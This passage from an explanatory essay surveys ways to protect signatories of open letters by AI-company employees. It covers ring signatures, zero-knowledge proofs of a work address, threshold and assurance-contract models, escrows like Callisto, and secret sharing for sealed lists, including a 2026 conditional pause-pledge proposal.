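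- Some colleagues may have no public key. Programmers often do, because GitHub publishes the keys they use to log in, but recruiters and office managers usually don't.

Ring signatures are also unfair to non-signatories. Ana can list the public keys of colleagues who have never seen the letter and would hate to have signed it, which makes them appear to be possible signatories. An employer might question all 200 people on the list. Including the entire staff is less unfair, because the list then reveals only who works there.

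### Proving a work address without showing it

Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs and doesn't require colleagues to have keys. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, in this case "I control an email address at this company", without revealing anything else.

Trapp describes a prototype that relies on an anti-spam feature of email. When an employee sends an email from work, the company's mail server attaches a digital signature showing that the message came from its domain. The tool makes up a shopping list, which the employee emails from their work account to their personal one. Requiring this text prevents someone who has only received an email from the company from using that email instead. The employee then uploads the message, and the tool checks the company's signature and issues a credential confirming that they have an address there without showing which one.

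The employer's records show only that an employee emailed herself a shopping list, which many people do. But the tool's server still receives the message, so Ana has to trust whoever runs it. With a zero-knowledge proof, her own computer checks the mail server's signature and produces a proof that the check succeeded, and she sends the proof without the email. The open-source project ZK Email has built software that works this way.

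Another prototype relies on the work addresses that sites such as LinkedIn have already confirmed for many people. A browser extension produces a cryptographic record of what LinkedIn's page shows and blanks out the name and full address. The method sends no new email that the employer could see. It also works for former employees who confirmed their address before leaving, which is useful to whistleblowers but would be a problem for a letter that claims to come from current staff.

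Neither method proves that someone is an employee in the usual sense, because contractors may also have company addresses. Double signing is again difficult to prevent. The obvious tag would be a hash of the email address, but the employer could match that against its staff directory, as it could with the hashes for We Will Not Be Divided. A safer tag needs a separate secret for each person that the employer can't guess, which brings back the problem of who issues the secret.

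No organiser of a major AI letter has reported using a ring signature or a zero-knowledge proof. One reason is probably lack of time. We Will Not Be Divided went from about 200 to more than 450 signatures within days, and its organisers had little time to explain unfamiliar software to frightened people. Signatories would also have to trust the software, because few of them can read the code and a malicious copy could record everyone who used it.

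An organiser could offer such a proof alongside the ordinary check, for people who would otherwise not sign, and mark those signatures on the page. Employees of AI companies are better placed than most people to inspect the code, and readers could check the marked signatures themselves. The organiser could also set a rule that no signatures appear until enough people have signed, since even a perfect proof does little to protect someone who is the only person at a small company to use it.

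## Names released only when enough people have signed

Many people would sign a letter as the 300th name but not as the third. If 400 colleagues at one company feel this way, the letter gets no signatures, even though they all agree with it. Anonymous signatures only partly solve the problem, because readers never learn who the supporters were. An organiser could instead collect real names, keep them private, and publish them all at once when there are enough to protect everyone on the list.

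### Ten willing employees and one signature

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. In Granovetter's example of a crowd of 100, one person will riot unprompted, one will join after one other person, one after two others, and so on up to 99, so everybody ends up rioting. If the person who needs one other rioter needs two instead, the first person riots alone. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe them very differently. Granovetter expected strikes to work the same way, with untenured teachers waiting for more colleagues to join than tenured teachers would.

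In Kuran's example, ten employees will each sign an open letter once enough others have. The first needs no other signatures, the second needs one, and so on up to nine for the tenth, so all ten sign. If the second employee waits for two signatures instead of one, only the first signs.

In the second case, two people will each sign only after two others have. Each would be comfortable on a list with the other and the first employee, but neither will sign before the other. If the organiser promises to publish nothing until three people have signed, all three can sign without the risk of being named alone. The published list then persuades the person who needs three signatures, then the one who needs four, and so on.

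| Earlier signatures each employee needs | Open list | Sealed list that opens at three |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 sign | 10 sign |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 signs | 10 sign |

The organiser doesn't know anyone's threshold, so three is a guess. In the second case, a list set to open at two signatures would never open, because only the first employee would be willing to be named with just one other person. A list set to open at ten would work, but it could fail to open if one person were on holiday.

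Granovetter found equally abrupt jumps in groups with a more ordinary spread of thresholds. If 100 people's thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people act when the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12.2, but practically everyone does when it is 12.3. Real groups may be less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave can make the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups, presumably because somebody who signs on impulse can fill a gap between thresholds, but an organiser can't count on that.

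### The conditional pledge of May 2026

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, suggested a sealed list for a pledge that would ask much more of signatories than stating an opinion. Each researcher would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier AI company signed the same pledge. The proposal leaves N and K open and provisionally lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

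The author took inspiration from biologists who had agreed to stop working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. A survey would first ask employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why. If enough were interested, a website would then collect real names, verify each person's employer and keep the names confidential. It would publish a running total for each company without identifying the companies, as in "Org. A: 27, Org B: 98". All the names would be released once every company reached N. Because the pledge is a promise to stop work, the public would then need the names to check who had kept it.

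The author thought the totals would be useful even if the walkout never happened, because they would show how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice to slow AI down. If few researchers signed, governments would have evidence that they couldn't rely on them to restrain the industry.

The author also acknowledged obstacles. They saw no risk-free way to confirm a work email address without alerting the employer. Signatories could lose their jobs and, in some cases, their visas, and some couldn't afford months without pay. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal, and the author asked whether a version that excluded these researchers would be worthwhile.

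One commenter doubted that a walkout would achieve much if progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers. They also estimated that companies such as Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. The author answered that most people thought companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that the chance to have a major impact might be disappearing. Two months later, Pacing the Frontier's signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which would make a walkout even less effective.

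Requiring N people at every company is probably the hardest part of the proposal. On the first day of Pacing the Frontier, only 18 of the 1,134 signatures came from outside Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. So xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek together supplied at most 18, even though the statement committed nobody to stopping work. If N had been 20, the pledge would have failed even if every signatory had been willing to make it. The organisers of a shorter pause could leave out the companies furthest behind, since a rival five months behind would have little chance to overtake during a two-month walkout.

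The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. Nobody appears to have built it.

### From streetlights to signatures

Economists have studied a similar arrangement called an assurance contract, in which people pay only if enough others do. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, considered neighbours who want a streetlight. Each offers any amount they like, and a collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost and refunds everyone if they don't.

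Suppose a light costs $90 and is worth $50 to each of three neighbours. If two of them offer $30 each, the third can pay $30 for something worth $50 or hold back and get no light. Each neighbour therefore has a reason to pay if the other two do. Nobody offering anything is also a stable outcome, because $30 from one person can't buy the light. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out by assuming, roughly, that people allow for a small chance that others will contribute. They then prove that the neighbours buy the light whenever it is worth more to them in total than it costs.

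The proof assumes that all the neighbours know exactly how much the light is worth to one another. Bagnoli and Lipman note that if they don't, they may offer too little. Employees considering a controversial letter have the same problem, since they don't know how many of their colleagues agree. Also, once an employer has seen a name, the organiser can't undo that the way a collector can refund money in full.

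Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, applies the idea to names. In his example, a university letter becomes public only when 200 faculty members have signed. Otherwise, the organisers destroy the letter and its signatures. He uses a mathematical model to compare such a contract with open signing. In the model, a few people, the vanguard, sign in either case. Everyone else worries about retaliation, which weakens as the list grows.

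In the model, the contract attracts more people than open signing if the exposure they avoid outweighs the trouble of signing a letter that may never be published. The threshold also has to be within reach, yet high enough that signers would be safe on a list of exactly that size. In Cashman's numerical example, people join once an index of how favourable conditions are reaches 0.618 with the contract, compared with 0.643 for open signing. The index has no natural units, but the gap suggests that a sealed list would rescue letters that were already close to succeeding and do little for the rest. If the names leak after a failure, the contract protects signers no better than an open letter and involves more paperwork.

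The first signatories matter because they make the threshold look reachable. An organiser should probably start with people who have little to fear from signing, such as professors with tenure or staff at companies that support the letter.

Cashman's main model assumes that any two lists of the same size are equally safe, but the SpaceX and Amazon cases cast doubt on this. Both employers picked out the most active people. A company that can't fire all 200 people on a list may still fire the three it finds easiest to replace.

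### Callisto's matched reports

An information escrow applies the same principle to secrets. A trusted intermediary holds information and passes it on only if a condition set in advance is met. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed using one for allegations of sexual harassment, because victims are often reluctant to make the first accusation when the accused can attack a lone accuser's credibility. The intermediary would hold each report until it had, say, three about the same person.

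An escrow can also make the reports more believable. Nobody knows whether an earlier report exists, so investigators have less reason to suspect that a later one was copied from it. Signatures on a sealed letter would similarly be more believable, because nobody could have signed just to avoid being missing from a public list.

Escrows work only if enough people use them. From 2001, Nebraska let people in lawsuits over money put confidential settlement offers in escrow. They deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled, apparently because most of the offers had no counterpart from the other side. In 2004, 773 people at Yale made 5,143 entries, each naming someone they were attracted to, and the system found 856 mutual matches. Ayres and Unkovic also worry that people might put complaints in escrow that they would otherwise have made directly, so they would let depositors go public alone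 at any time. An organiser of a sealed letter should give signatories the same option, because people willing to sign openly may otherwise end up on a list that is never published.

Callisto, an American non-profit, has run an escrow for survivors of sexual assault for years. Anyone with a US university email address can enter details that identify an attacker, such as a social media account (Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, 2026). If two people enter the same details, a lawyer contacts each of them separately, and they decide whether to meet, report the attacker or do nothing. The service opened nationally in October 2023. Callisto says that 15% of the entries in a two-year pilot produced a match, and its *Our Impact* reports some matches of three or more survivors.

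Callisto shows that people will trust an intermediary with very sensitive information. But Callisto releases that information to a lawyer, while a sealed letter would make the signatories' names public, including to their employers.

### Splitting the key between several people

An organiser who holds a sealed list alone can leak it, lose it or receive a court order to hand it over. The organiser can reduce these risks by encrypting the names and dividing the key among several trustees. The standard method for dividing the key is Shamir's secret sharing.

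Suppose the key is the number 5, and any two of three trustees should be able to open the list. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts.

1. The organiser picks a random number, in this case 3, and draws the line *y* = 5 + 3*x*. The key is the line's height at *x* = 0.
2. The trustees receive the heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. These are their shares.
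3. The organiser destroys the key and the line.
4. When enough people have signed, two trustees combine their shares. The first two find that the line rises by 11 − 8 = 3 at each step, so one step back from 8 gives the key, 5. The first and third find a rise of 6 over two steps, which is again 3 per step and gives the same answer.

A single trustee learns nothing about the key. The first trustee knows only that the line passes through 8 at *x* = 1. The key could be 5 with a slope of 3, but it could also be 12 with a slope of 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves 8 after subtracting 17. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the organiser chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. Real keys are much larger numbers. To require three trustees, an organiser can use a curve with an *x*² term instead of a line, since two points don't determine such a curve.

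The organiser in this example still knew the key at the start. *SeCritMass* (Breuer, 2024) avoids this by having the trustees create the key together. Each picks a random number, and the key is the total, modulo 17 in this example. If three trustees pick 4, 9 and 9, the total is 22 and the key is 5, but none of them knows the key.

Breuer's design also removes the need for anyone to decide when to open the list. For a petition that requires 100 signatures, the key to the names is the sum of 100 fragments, and the trustees publish one fragment with each valid signature. After 99 signatures, the last fragment could still be any number, so the key is still unknown. After the hundredth, anyone can add up the fragments and read every name. Separate validators check each signatory's identity without learning which petition the person is signing. The design is a proof of concept, and no AI letter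 is known to have used it.

Callisto uses secret sharing differently, because the reports themselves act as shares. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) explains that a single report reveals nothing, but two reports about the same attacker supply two points on the same line, which unlock both reports for an outside lawyer. Callisto's employees never hold a key, because a court could order them to decrypt the reports if they did. OpenAI has subpoenaed its critics, so the organisers of AI letters have good reason to copy this rule.

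Trustees are more useful if they have little in common. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) proposes a group with independent interests, which for an AI letter might include a trade union, a university and a law firm. The paper also proposes letting each person set their own threshold, and Breuer suggests something similar. One employee could agree to appear on a list of ten and another only on a list of 100, so the organiser would no longer have to guess the right number. With the ten employees above, the system would find that everyone's condition holds if all ten sign, and publish all ten names.

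*A cryptographic solution to securely aggregate allegations* describes an earlier idea for keeping legislators' votes encrypted until a majority has voted yes. Members could then support a bill that most of them privately favour without being the first to do so publicly. But if the bill failed, constituents would never find out how their representative had voted, which is a much bigger loss than not knowing who signed a failed letter.

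### Leaks, infiltrators and old signatures

Splitting the key makes an early leak less likely. Suppose five trustees hold shares, any three can open the list, and each has an independent 10% chance of leaking. The chance that three or more leak is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single organiser. If each trustee also has an independent 10% chance of losing a share, the chance that the list becomes unreadable is about 0.9% too, because three shares would have to be lost. But the risks may not be independent, since one court could order all five trustees to cooperate if they live in the same country.

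Breuer warns that a dishonest organiser could also set up a fake petition as a trap and secretly keep the key, so his design lets anyone check that the trustees have created and divided the key properly. Few signatories could check this themselves, so most would have to rely on an expert or on the organisation's reputation.

Even an honest organisation may have to close. Callisto (2024) announced in September that it needed $1 million to stay open, stopped accepting new accounts, and warned that it would have to delete its data if it closed and nobody took over the technology. Donations saved it within two months. Deleting a sealed list protects the people on it but loses every signature, so organisers should say in advance who would take over the list if they closed.

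False signatures are much more dangerous on a sealed list than on an ordinary letter, because they can trigger the list's release. Suppose a list opens at 100 names and 60 employees have signed sincerely. A manager who hears about it could ask 40 loyal employees to sign. The list would open, the 40 would say they had never meant it, and the other 60 would be exposed with far fewer allies than the organiser had promised. An employment check wouldn't help, since all 40 work there.

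Callisto has a similar problem. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that attackers often enter their own details, so the lawyer has to verify each report before putting anyone in touch. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes making false accusations traceable. That may deter a false accuser, but it would hardly deter employees who sign because their manager asked them to. Cashman suggests waiting for extra names. If 200 sincere signatories are enough to be safe and at most 20 may be infiltrators, the names should be released at 220 signatures. But the number of infiltrators is hard to estimate, and a hostile employer with thousands of staff could supply far more than 20.

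People also change jobs while they wait. The May 2026 proposal depends on counts at each company, so a signatory who moved from Google to Anthropic would count towards the wrong total. Under the proposal, people should revoke their pledge when they leave, but some will forget. Breuer's design doesn't let anyone withdraw. This stops employers from forcing people to remove their names, but it makes the design unsuitable for a promise tied to a particular job. An organiser could ask signatories to confirm every three months that they still work at the same company, and drop those who don't reply.

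Signatories' circumstances can change before a pledge reaches its threshold. Someone who agreed in May to stop work for three months may have a new baby or a pending visa application by the following spring. Breuer suggests an expiry date, after which the trustees delete what remains of the key and the petition can never be opened. For a letter of opinion, a deadline of a few weeks would probably be enough. A promise to stop work needs more care, and the organiser could follow Callisto's practice of speaking to each person privately before taking any further step. If enough people withdrew at that point to bring the total below the threshold, the names would stay sealed.

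A public tally can help or hurt a campaign. If it shows 480 of the 500 signatures needed, hesitant people can see that they will soon have company, and under the May 2026 proposal signatories would also know to prepare for a walkout. If it stays at 27 for two months, colleagues have little reason to sign and managers have little reason to worry. An infiltrator can also use the tally to work out how many false signatures would trigger the release of the names. Masking the companies' names may not hide much, because anyone who had seen the Pacing the Frontier list would guess that the largest total belonged to Anthropic.

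Cashman distinguishes between hiding the names after a failed attempt and hiding the attempt itself. His ideal version does both, so an employer never learns of a campaign it could punish people for joining. That would be difficult at a company where the organiser has to tell hundreds of people about the letter. A workable compromise is to publish no total until the list has, say, 80% of the signatures it needs. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice did something similar in 2025 when it withheld its signatories' job titles until 1,000 people had signed, although signatories had only the group's word that it would wait.
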